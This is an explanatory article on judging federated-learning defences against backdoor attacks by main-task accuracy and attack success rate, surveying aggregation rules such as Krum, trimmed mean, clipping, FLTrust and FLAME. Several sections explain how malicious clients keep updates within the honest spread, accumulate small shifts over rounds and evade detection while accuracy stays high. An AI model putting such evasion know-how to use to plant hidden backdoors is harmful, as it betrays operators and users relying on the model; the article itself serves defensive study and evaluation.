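# Judging robust federated aggregation on main-task accuracy and attack success rate

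## Federated aggregation, backdoors and the two scores

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not pool. The parties, or clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training material but much of it is too private to upload. By 2020 Google was using federated learning for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard and WeBank was using it to predict credit risk, according to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020).

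Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check that a client trained honestly. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, which makes the shared model give an attacker's chosen label to any input carrying a particular trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels. To counter this, researchers have proposed aggregation rules that select, trim, clip or reweight the clients' contributions, and they usually judge these rules on two numbers. Main-task accuracy (MTA) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. A good defence keeps MTA high and ASR low.

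### One training round

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server holds a model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers. It picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ starts from that model and makes several passes over its own $n_k$ training examples to produce a local model. The client's update, $\Delta_k$, is the local model minus $w_t$. The clients send their updates to the server, which combines them into one using an aggregation rule. The server adds the result to $w_t$ to get $w_{t+1}$, the starting model for the next round.

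The standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. In the form that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) use in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, it reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, the fraction of the averaged step that the server actually takes. A client with twice the data counts twice. That is sensible among honest clients and risky otherwise, since a client reports its own $n_k$ and can inflate it. Many security papers therefore give every client equal weight and still call the result FedAvg. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found both versions serving as the undefended baseline in published work, so two FedAvg rows in two papers need not describe the same procedure.

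Random selection also makes the number of malicious clients vary from round to round. In the benchmark's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, and the attacker controls 10 of the 100. On average one malicious client takes part, but about a third of rounds contain none and some contain several. Real deployments are far larger. Sun and colleagues mention ten million clients or more, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a round.

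An honest client's data is rarely a representative sample of all clients' data. Data is independent and identically distributed (IID) across clients when each client's examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and non-IID when the distribution differs from client to client. McMahan and colleagues treat non-IID data as the normal condition of federated learning. Non-IID data matters for defence because it makes honest updates disagree with one another, so an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

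Some datasets are already divided this way, such as handwriting sorted by writer. For others, the experimenter has to create the unevenness, usually with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of proportions that add up to one. For each client, the experimenter draws a list of class proportions and fills the client's dataset to match. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) uses $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $q$ is the client's list of proportions, $p$ is the class mix of the whole population and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. With a very large $\alpha$, every client has the mix $p$, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class.

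The meaning of $\alpha$ varies between papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) draws from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1})$, which gives each class the parameter $\alpha$. In the 2019 form, with ten equally common classes, each class gets only $\alpha/10$. So $\alpha = 0.5$ in the 2026 paper, which describes that setting as severe, corresponds to $\alpha = 5$ in the 2019 form. If a class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, its share has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points at $\alpha = 0.5$ in the 2026 form and about 24 points in the 2019 form. Dao and colleagues list backdoor papers that use 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, but readers cannot tell how far apart those settings are without knowing which formula each paper used.

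### Rules that limit what one client can do

Plain averaging cannot protect against even one malicious client. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a client that knows what the others will send can choose its own update to make any fixed weighted sum, including a plain average, come out at whatever value it wants. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may behave arbitrarily.) Rules that try to do better are called robust aggregation, and they fall roughly into four families.

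The first selects updates by distance. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, keeps one update and discards the rest. Suppose $n$ updates arrive and at most $f$ are malicious. The server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and keeps the update with the lowest score. The sum is limited to near neighbours because, if it ran over all updates, some attackers could send extreme values to drag the centre of the whole set towards an accomplice. Krum's guarantee needs $2f + 2 < n$ and assumes that honest updates are IID. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ lowest-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest ones, and practitioners tend to prefer it. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, offer what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The proof bounds how far the output can be from the average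 of the honest updates, relative to how much the honest updates differ among themselves. It does not cover triggered inputs.

Coordinate-wise rules treat each model parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two of them, the median and the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. If five clients propose 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9 for one parameter, the mean is 1.96, the median is 0.2, and the trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is about 0.23. The server must trim at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, so the trimmed mean needs an honest majority.

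Clipping limits the length of an update without changing its direction. If the length $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ exceeds a bound $M$, the server multiplies the update by $M / \lVert \Delta_k \rVert$. Sun and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with one attacker in every round. In most rounds, nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2, and a bound of 3 largely stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task. A bound of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but adding a little random noise after clipping helped. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) first clusters the clients' models by direction and removes the outliers, then clips, then adds noise. The first two steps are meant to reduce the amount of noise needed. Other authors classify FLAME as anomaly detection because it filters out outliers.

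The last family weights clients by the direction of their updates. FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) describe in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reduces the influence of clients whose updates keep resembling one another. It assumes that accounts controlled by one attacker share an aim, while honest clients with their own data do not. This is nearly the reverse of Krum, which favours updates with close neighbours, and an attack that fits one assumption may well violate the other. In FLTrust, from Cao and colleagues, the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and compares every client's update with the result. A client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server then rescales all client updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.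 Fewer than 100 clean examples were enough in Cao and colleagues' tests. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning, though how much this matters presumably depends on the application.

### Untargeted poisoning and backdoors

Krum and the coordinate-wise rules were developed to counter untargeted poisoning, a cruder threat than backdoors. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants to make the model wrong as often as possible or keep training from converging. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, an untargeted attack designed for Krum raised a digit classifier's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90, which anyone with a test set would notice. Sun and colleagues call untargeted attacks easier to detect for this reason, and Nguyen and colleagues think a server can defeat them by checking how well clients' uploaded models perform.

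A backdoor attacker wants the opposite on ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, describe an attacker whose aim is a shared model with high accuracy on its main task and on the backdoor task as well. They found that one malicious client in a single round could bring the model to 100% on the backdoor task. Nguyen and colleagues write the aim as a condition on the poisoned model $G'$, compared with the model $G$ that training would otherwise have produced:

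$$f(G', x) = \begin{cases} c' \neq f(G, x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the trigger set} \\ f(G, x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f(G, x)$ is the label model $G$ gives to input $x$, and $c'$ is the wrong label the attacker has chosen. The lower line is part of the attacker's goal, so to the extent that the attack succeeds, $G'$ and $G$ have the same accuracy on a test set without triggers, however large the set is.

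(Papers also distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training examples on the clients it controls, from model poisoning, in which it manipulates the training process or the update itself. This is a distinction of method rather than aim. In the survey and benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *SoK*, model poisoning is mainly untargeted and data poisoning typically targeted, but the two distinctions do not coincide.)

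In a small experiment by Fung and colleagues, ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit, and two malicious clients held 1s labelled as 7s. The attack lowered accuracy on the other nine digits only from 90.2% to 88.8%, but it raised the share of 1s that the model read as 7s from 0% to 96.2%. Accuracy on those nine digits alone would therefore not have exposed the attack. The attack used no trigger and affected the whole class of 1s, so accuracy on that digit fell from 96.5% to zero. If each digit makes up a tenth of the test set, overall accuracy drops from about 91% to about 80%, which an attentive operator would notice. An attack with a trigger avoids this drop because the model still reads ordinary 1s correctly and misreads only the marked ones.

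### Main-task accuracy and attack success rate

Write $f$ for the trained shared model, $x$ for a test input and $y$ for its correct label. Then

$$\mathrm{MTA} = P\big(f(x) = y\big)$$

is the probability that the model labels a randomly drawn ordinary input correctly. For the other score, let $T$ be the operation that adds the trigger to an input, so that $T(x)$ is the triggered version of $x$, and let $t$ be the target label, the one the attacker wants. Then

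$$\mathrm{ASR} = P\big(f(T(x)) = t \,\big|\, y \neq t\big)$$

The bar means "given that", so the probability covers only inputs whose correct label is not the target. If the attack's target is "bird", labeling an image of a bird as "bird" is no evidence of the attack. In practice, both scores are proportions of a finite test set, and how they are computed can change the result considerably.

Some triggers are natural features of the input rather than changes made to it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues study such backdoors, for instance a model that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. To measure ASR, the evaluator has to collect images with the feature and compute the share that receive the target label. Some papers call ASR "backdoor accuracy", and some report the test error rate, which is one minus MTA.

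"High" and "low" need reference points. For MTA, the natural one is FedAvg with no attack, which Cao and colleagues also use as the standard a defence should meet. For ASR, it is FedAvg under the same attack. Comparing a defence's two scores with these references gives four possible outcomes.

| MTA | ASR | What it means for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model is useful and this attack failed |
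| High | High | The model looks healthy and the attacker controls it on triggered inputs |
| Low | Low | The attack failed, but the model does its ordinary job badly |
| Low | High | The model is poor, and triggered inputs still get the attacker's label |

An operator who measures only accuracy cannot tell the first two rows of the table apart, and would deploy both models with equal confidence. The boundary between them is also less sharp than it looks in the table. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping on CIFAR-10 cut backdoor accuracy from 90% with no defence to 26% and left ordinary performance intact. The attacker still gets the chosen label about one time in four, and whether that counts as "low" depends on what the model is for and how often the attacker can try.

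A defence can easily score low on both MTA and ASR. Yin and colleagues give the extreme example of a server that outputs zero whatever the clients send, so attackers can't influence it but it learns nothing. A defence that discards or shrinks too much of the honest clients' updates moves towards this extreme, so a low ASR can only be judged together with the MTA.

Low accuracy with a high ASR can mean that the defence has damaged training and let the backdoor through, but it can also occur without an attacker. A collapsed model that gives every input the same label scores about 10% MTA on ten balanced classes. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the target and zero otherwise. Once a model has collapsed, neither a high nor a low ASR is good evidence about backdoors.

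So neither number means much without the other. Even together, they describe only one model, trained with one division of the data among clients, one share of malicious participants and one attack with its own trigger and target. But papers on defences tend to draw conclusions about the defence itself, and Zhang and colleagues and Dao and colleagues complain that researchers test their methods against only a few attacks, in settings that differ from paper to paper. What can we conclude about a defence from its MTA and ASR together?

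## Why accuracy stays high when a defence is evaded

High MTA alone is not evidence that a defence worked. In *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) trained a phishing-email classifier across 100 clients with non-IID data. The server drew 20 clients per round, and the attacker controlled a fifth of all clients throughout training. The trigger was an unusual value in one of the 45 numerical features describing each email, and the target label was "not phishing". Wang and colleagues tested FedAvg, their own defence and twelve others. All fourteen reached 99.9% accuracy, the same as training without an attack. With eight of the twelve other defences, ASR was also 99.9%, the same as with no defence.

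They ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10 and on a task that classifies the sentiment of Twitter posts. Some of the results, with MTA before the slash and ASR after it, in per cent:

| | CIFAR-10 | Twitter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.8 / 0.0 | 73.1 / 9.5 | 99.9 / 0.0 |
| FedAvg | 67.9 / 71.7 | 72.2 / 44.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 54.1 / 92.3 | 72.7 / 65.6 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 68.7 / 51.2 | 72.8 / 64.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
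| Geometric median | 68.5 / 85.3 | 71.8 / 70.4 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| FLTrust | 67.1 / 57.4 | 69.1 / 47.3 | 99.9 / 33.3 |
| Invariant aggregator | 67.7 / 0.1 | 68.7 / 29.6 | 99.9 / 0.0 |

(The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The invariant aggregator, Wang and colleagues' own rule, takes a trimmed mean and leaves a parameter unchanged if too few clients agree on the direction in which to move it.)

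Accuracy varies on CIFAR-10 and Twitter, but it is a poor guide to which models have a working backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median is slightly more accurate than the invariant aggregator, but its ASR is 85.3%, compared with 0.1%. On Twitter, the trimmed mean has the highest accuracy of any defence, yet the attack succeeds more often against it than against plain averaging. Wang and colleagues chose an attack that suits their argument, and their own method comes out ahead, so the table is weak evidence about which defence is best. It is much stronger evidence that accuracy can stay high when an attack succeeds, since one clear case is enough to show that. Four things explain how this happens.

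### Clean inputs and triggered inputs

The simplest reason is that evaluators measure MTA on clean inputs and ASR on inputs that contain the trigger, so MTA can be the same whether ASR is 0% or 100%.

The separation is less complete when the trigger is a natural feature, such as a car's colour, because a few ordinary test inputs will have it. Let $q$ be the share of clean test inputs that activate the backdoor. Write $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the model's accuracy on those inputs without and with the backdoor, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ for its accuracy on all the others. The backdoor then lowers MTA by

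$$q\,(a_0 - a_1) + (1-q)\,(b_0 - b_1)$$

Accuracy lies between zero and one, so the first term cannot exceed $q$. If the model is unchanged on all other inputs, the second term is zero and MTA can fall by at most $q$.

In practice $q$ can be tiny. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used three natural features of CIFAR-10 images as triggers: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). The green cars make up 0.06% of 50,000 images. A test set of 10,000 with the same proportion would contain six, and a model that misclassified all six would lose 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. The sampling error of a 90% accuracy measured on 10,000 images is about 0.3 points, five times that loss.

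When a backdoor covers a whole class, $q$ is large and overall accuracy drops noticeably. In Fung and colleagues' experiment with misread 1s, $q$ would be a tenth on a balanced test set, and overall accuracy fell by slightly more than ten percentage points. The misread 1s account for 9.65 points of the drop, and about 1.3 more come from the second term, because the attack also slightly lowered accuracy on the other nine digits.

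Nothing in the arithmetic keeps that second term small, and a careless attack could wreck the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

### Room for a second task

The drop in accuracy usually stays small partly because the attacker works to keep it small. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe their 2018 attack as learning two tasks at once. The malicious client trains on ordinary, correctly labelled examples along with the backdoor examples, so its update improves main-task accuracy or at least doesn't reduce it. Their single-round attack left main-task accuracy unchanged. They also noted that when the trigger was a pixel pattern and the client trained on too little ordinary data, the model overfitted and labelled most images as birds, which an operator would have noticed immediately.

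The attacker also needs a model that can hold both tasks, and large neural networks have ample capacity for this. Wang and colleagues explain this through the loss landscape, which is the model's error on some data as a function of all its parameters. Around a trained model, the parameters can usually move a long way in some directions while the error on ordinary data hardly changes. A region is called $\gamma$-flat in a set of directions if the gradient in those directions, which measures how steeply the error changes, is never longer than $\gamma$. Moving the parameters a distance $s$ in those directions within the region then changes the error on ordinary data by at most $\gamma s$. If $\gamma$ is small, an attacker can move the model far enough to install a backdoor while barely changing its ordinary behaviour.

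Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction model illustrates this spare capacity. About 94% of its parameters are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger is a rare sentence, honest clients seldom change the parameters that the backdoor uses. Main-task accuracy hardly depends on those parameters, and ordinary training does not restore them.

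Flatness also makes the attack easier. Honest clients update parameters by following their gradients, which are small in a flat direction, so a modest malicious update can outweigh theirs in the average. Wang and colleagues show that such an update can defeat FLTrust, because FLTrust's trust score depends on the direction of the whole update. The malicious update can agree with the server's in the steep directions, which dominate the comparison, and differ in a flat one.

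### Updates within the honest spread

Most robust aggregation rules compare the lengths, angles and distances of updates without testing how an update changes the model's answers. They are based on the assumption that a malicious update will look unusual. A small example shows how far a defence can rely on that assumption.

Suppose a model has two parameters and a round has ten clients, nine of them honest. The first parameter determines accuracy on ordinary inputs, and all ten clients propose raising it by 1. The second has almost no effect on ordinary inputs, but the backdoor depends on it. The honest clients propose changing it by −0.5, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which average zero. The server finds the median of the ten proposals for the second parameter, discards any client whose proposal is more than 1 away from it, and averages the updates from the rest.

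Suppose the malicious client proposes 6. The median is 0.1, so the proposal is 5.9 away and the server discards it. The remaining nine proposals average zero, so the backdoor parameter does not move, whereas plain averaging would have moved it by 0.6. Now suppose the client proposes 0.5. The median is still 0.1, so the proposal is 0.4 away, and two honest clients' proposals are further from the median. The server keeps all ten, and the backdoor parameter moves by 0.05 in the attacker's direction. In both cases the first parameter rises by 1, so main-task accuracy is the same.

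With non-IID data, the honest proposals spread out. If they were twice as far apart, from −1.0 to 1.0, the median would be 0.2 and the honest client at −1.0 would be 1.2 away from it. The server could keep its cut-off at 1, which would exclude that client and reduce accuracy, or double the cut-off to 2, which would also double the largest shift a malicious client could cause, from 0.11 to 0.22.

A better rule can reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give a lower limit. Let $\delta$ be the share of malicious updates, let $\mu$ be the average that honest updates have in expectation, and let $\rho^2$ bound the expected squared distance between two honest updates. Then for any aggregation rule there are cases in which its output $\hat{x}$ satisfies

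$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} - \mu \rVert^2 \;\geq\; \delta \rho^2$$

Adding more clients does not reduce the error, because the result depends on the malicious share $\delta$ and not on the number of clients. When a tenth of updates are malicious, the typical error is about a third of the distance between two honest updates. The result assumes IID honest updates and covers only the error in the average, so it shows how far an attacker may be able to shift the average but not whether that shift is enough to plant a backdoor.

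In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences that try to identify malicious clients and exclude them before aggregation. They used six datasets and, in the default set-up, 100 clients with 25 per round. The attacker controlled 30% of participants and used DBA, in which each malicious client trains on only one part of the trigger. They regard DBA as the simplest attack. They tested the defences on IID data and in six non-IID settings. Four of these gave clients different mixes of classes (label skew), one added different amounts of noise to clients' images, and one gave clients different amounts of data. They counted a defence as successful if it kept ASR below 20% and lowered MTA by no more than 3% compared with FedAvg.

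| Defence | Main failures | ASR there |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Strongest Dirichlet label skew | 91.87% |
| FreqFed | Strongest Dirichlet label skew | 93.45% |
| FLDetector | Strongest Dirichlet label skew | 96.3% |
| FLShield | Severe label skew | Above 93% |
| FoolsGold | Label skew | Above 92% |
| FL-Defender | Label skew | Above 95% |
| CrowdGuard | Label skew, unequal amounts of data | Above 90% |
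| FLTrust | Non-IID data generally | Above 92% |
| Multi-metrics | Non-IID data generally | Mostly above 90% |

The strongest Dirichlet setting has $\alpha = 0.1$. (This $\alpha$ differs in meaning from the two described earlier, because Ye and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution to divide each class among the clients rather than to give each client a mix of classes.) FLAME, FreqFed and FLDetector succeeded in most milder settings, but on CIFAR-10 FLAME began to fail once $\alpha$ dropped below about 0.4.

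The reasons differ between defences, but in each case the quantity meant to reveal a backdoor also changes with a client's mix of classes. FL-Defender and FoolsGold examine the network's last layer, which turns internal features into class scores. A backdoor affects that layer, but so do the proportions of cat and lorry images in a client's data. CrowdGuard compares how models respond to other clients' data. An honest client with mostly one class produces a model that favours that class, which looks much like a model that favours a target label. Under FLTrust, an honest client looks suspicious if its data differs from the server's.

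"Non-IID" is therefore too broad a label to predict whether a defence will fail. Giving clients images with different amounts of noise barely changed the results, while giving them different mixes of classes changed the results a great deal. In an extreme case, where each honest client held a single class and the attacker used mislabelled examples unlike anything in the honest data, only FoolsGold succeeded. It relies on malicious clients resembling one another more than honest clients do, which was true in this case. FLDetector and FLShield failed because they rely on honest clients behaving more predictably or making smaller errors than malicious ones, and here the opposite was true.

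Other comparisons mostly agree that non-IID data favours the attacker. In *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange updates without a central server, Multi-Krum was among the best defences on IID data but among those that lost most on non-IID data, judged by ASR averaged over attacks and datasets. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) attributes the weakness of many existing defences to the same difficulty of telling unusual data from a backdoor. *MARS* (2025) reports an exception with 3DFed, an attack that disguises its updates. FLAME worked against it on nearly IID data and failed completely on non-IID data, as expected, but FLDetector did worse on the nearly IID data. *MARS* suggests that 3DFed may have to alter its models less when data is IID, which would mean that the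 attack's behaviour also depends on the data.

Ye and colleagues also found more failures when they replaced the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 34-layer and 50-layer versions. This fits the idea that larger models have more spare capacity, but they attribute it to honest clients' training diverging more when the model is complex, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

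Li and Dai provide the most direct evidence that distinctness matters. In *BackdoorIndicator*, they kept the data fixed and varied only how far the malicious updates stood out. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with 100 clients, ten per round, on strongly non-IID data. One client was malicious, and the defence was FLAME. TPR is the share of malicious updates that FLAME flagged, and FPR is the share of honest updates that it flagged.

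| Malicious updates | TPR | FPR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distinct | 100% | 33.6% | 13.0% |
| Less distinct | 38.8% | 40.1% | 90.8% |
| Still less distinct | 1.6% | 44.0% | 88.1% |
| Least distinct | 0% | 44.2% | 83.0% |

The attacker loses little by being inconspicuous. ASR falls from 90.8% to 83.0% between the second row and the last, while detection disappears. Partial detection did not lower ASR, which was highest in the second row even though FLAME caught nearly two in five malicious updates there. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that a defence generally needed a TPR above 95% to succeed. In their experiments, FLTrust typically caught about half of the malicious clients, and ASR stayed above 92%.

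In the last row FLAME's filter was worse than useless. Consider a round with the malicious client and nine honest ones. FLAME discards about four of the honest updates and keeps the malicious one, so the malicious client's share of the accepted updates rises from a tenth to about a sixth. A log from this server would show it rejecting clients in every round, and an operator could easily take that for a defence at work. (The opposite also occurs, with a defence that flags almost nobody.)

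Li and Dai give no MTA in this table, so it is evidence only about detection and ASR. It also covers only one defence, one dataset and one fairly simple attack. However, Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. Several defences did better when malicious clients poisoned more of their data or trained on it for longer, because the malicious updates then stood out more. A defence that stops an aggressive attack may therefore fail against a milder one.

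### Small shifts that add up

The accepted malicious update in the ten-client example moved the second parameter by only 0.05. One such step is probably harmless, but training runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Clipping makes the per-round limit easy to calculate. Suppose the server clips every update to length $M$ and averages $n$ updates with equal weight, and $m$ of them are malicious. Each malicious update contributes a vector no longer than $M/n$ to the average, so together they can shift the model by at most

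$$\frac{mM}{n}$$

per round, if the server takes the full averaged step. They reach this limit when they all have length $M$ and point the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues use the same argument to explain why clipping limits the damage in a single round. Over $T$ rounds the limit becomes $TmM/n$. With ten clients, one of them malicious, and a clipping bound of 3, that is 0.3 in one round and 30 in a hundred, ten times the longest update that the server accepts.

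Honest disagreement builds up more slowly than the malicious shift. In the ten-client example, suppose the nine honest proposals for the second parameter vary independently from round to round, by as much as they vary within one round. Their contribution to the average then fluctuates by about 0.09 per round, nearly twice the malicious shift of 0.05, so a single round would not reveal the attack. Because independent fluctuations partly cancel, their total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds it is about 0.9, while the malicious shifts, which all point the same way, add up to 5.

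This calculation leaves out the honest clients' resistance. If a shift hurts performance on their data, their next updates will partly undo it. Suppose they undo a fraction $\lambda$ of the accumulated shift $d_t$ in each round, while malicious clients add $s$:

$$d_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,d_t + s$$

The shift then levels off at $s/\lambda$. With $s = 0.05$, it levels off at 0.5 if honest clients undo a tenth of it each round, and at 50 if they undo a thousandth. Clipping works if this limit is below the shift the backdoor needs, which may be why Sun and colleagues found that a bound of 3 largely stopped an attack that succeeded with a bound of 5. In a flat direction, $\lambda$ is close to zero, so keeping the shift per round small gives little protection.

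Karimireddy and colleagues prove a related result for rules that ignore history. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum use only the current round's updates, so the server cannot link a client's small pushes across rounds. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the final error stays at least on the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, however long training lasts. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ (in this formula) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Flatter problems have smaller $\mu$, so their unavoidable error is larger, much as the ceiling $s/\lambda$ rises when honest clients resist less. The theorem is about attacks on the main task, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem. The result supports the account of how small shifts accumulate, but it does not prove that a backdoor will survive.

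Their remedy is for clients to send a running average of their gradients, known as momentum, instead of the latest one. Averaging shrinks the honest clients' random variation but not a steady malicious push, which becomes easier to detect. This requires clients that return often and keep their identities. Their experiments used at most 25 clients, all of which took part in every round. With ten million phones and 1,000 per round, a given phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds, so it has almost no history to average.

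The effects of real attacks also compound over rounds. Ye and colleagues point out that once a malicious update gets through, the server sends the altered model to every client in the next round. Honest clients then start from a model that already contains some of the backdoor, which makes their updates a worse standard of comparison. Li and Dai conclude that clipping and noise slow a backdoor down, but that an attacker who keeps taking part or controls several clients in a round can still plant one.

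### What an operator would notice

Besides checking a single accuracy figure, an operator can follow accuracy from round to round, break it down by class, test individual clients' models and read the defence's log.

Tracking accuracy over time would catch an attack that damages the main task, but it would miss one that leaves it intact, and it can mislead. In the early rounds of a non-IID experiment on traffic signs in *FL-PBM* (2026), FedAvg had a clean accuracy of about 60% and an ASR above 90%. A defence called LPSF raised clean accuracy to nearly 95%, but ASR was still 80%. An operator tracking only accuracy would have seen a large improvement and probably stopped worrying.

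A drop from the expected accuracy is also hard to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.9% under attack. An operator who knew the first figure might well have investigated, but the operator of a live system has no attack-free copy of the same training run. The gap also would not have shown which models were backdoored, because the invariant aggregator, which had an ASR of 0.1%, was about as accurate as FedAvg.

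Accuracy by class would expose an attack like the one on the digit 1, where the model misclassifies a whole class. It would not expose an added trigger, because no example in the clean test set contains one. Accuracy on narrower groups could expose a natural trigger, since a model that classifies every green car as a bird scores zero on green cars even if MTA barely changes. But the evaluator would have to think of testing green cars and find enough pictures of them.

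Testing each client's model on clean data is no better. A backdoored model is designed to do well on clean data, while an honest client whose data covers only one or two classes may produce a model that does badly on the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server should accept such low-accuracy models, because learning from unusual data is the point of federated learning. The server also cannot inspect individual models at all under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows it only the combined update.

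Some checks do look for the backdoor itself. In trigger inversion, the defender searches for a change that would move many inputs to one label, then corrects the model's response to it. FLIP, which uses this idea, reduced ASR to zero on the phishing task and to 25.0% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues argue that the method is weaker against natural features, because a trigger without a fixed shape or position is hard to reconstruct, and an imprecise reconstruction may fail to remove the backdoor.

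Li and Dai found that training a second backdoor with the same target label helps an earlier one survive, and they propose an active check based on this. Before sending out the model, the server adds a harmless test task, using data unlike the clients'. If the task survives unusually well in a client's returned model, the server excludes that client as suspicious. The check tests the model's behaviour and does not depend on how far an update lies from the others. Its weakness, according to *Coward* (2025), is that neural networks tend to assign unfamiliar inputs to arbitrary classes with high confidence, so the server may treat a bias in the model as evidence of a backdoor.

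The most reliable check is to measure ASR. A researcher who planted the backdoor can do this in minutes, but the operator of a real system cannot, because they do not know the trigger or the target and may not know that there is an attacker.

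## Choosing the attacks and the test conditions

To measure ASR, an evaluator has to plant a backdoor and decide how many clients attack, how often, with what trigger and on what data. Each of these choices can make a defence look better than it is. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, ASR under Krum on CIFAR-10 was 1.8% against one kind of trigger but reached 100% against another, with the same data, model and share of malicious clients.

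### What defence papers usually test

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and found six common weaknesses in how researchers evaluate these defences.

| Weakness | How common | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% use only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | The attack may fail because the task is easy |
| IID client data | About 50% | Honest updates agree, so malicious ones stand out |
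| Slow training | About 40% use FedSGD, in which clients send a single gradient | The attacker has more rounds in which to do damage |
| Small scale | Only 24% test large populations of devices | Some defences need every client in every round |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | Random noise or flipped labels are easy to resist |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% evaluate clients separately | An average can hide clients the model serves badly |

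Most of these make a defence look better directly. Slow training does so indirectly, by making the attack look more damaging and so giving the defence more to repair. FedRecover tries to reconstruct the model that training would have produced without the malicious clients, using updates the server has stored. In its original evaluation on MNIST, training used FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and an attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues used FedAvg with well-chosen settings, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy by only two points. They also found that, on a harder handwriting task, FedRecover reached about 76%, while retraining from scratch on the honest clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication.

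All of their re-evaluations use untargeted attacks, which they consider stronger than backdoors because such attacks harm predictions on every input. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how test conditions affect accuracy, but they don't report attack success rate. Only some of the lessons carry over to backdoors.

### Five triggers against eight aggregation rules

Dao and colleagues built their benchmark so that researchers could compare backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions. Their main CIFAR-10 experiments use an 18-layer network and non-IID data. On average, one of the ten clients in each round is malicious. Whenever the server picks a malicious client, that client poisons 20 of every 64 training examples.

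The attack starts only once the model has converged, and it lasts 300 rounds. The server first trains for a while with the defence switched on, because a rule such as clipping changes how the model develops and a sudden switch could distort the comparison. After the attack, training continues for another 300 rounds to show how long the backdoor lasts. The server has no clean data of its own, which rules out FLTrust. The second image dataset, FEMNIST, contains handwritten characters in 62 classes. Each of its 3,550 clients corresponds to one writer, and the server draws 30 clients per round.

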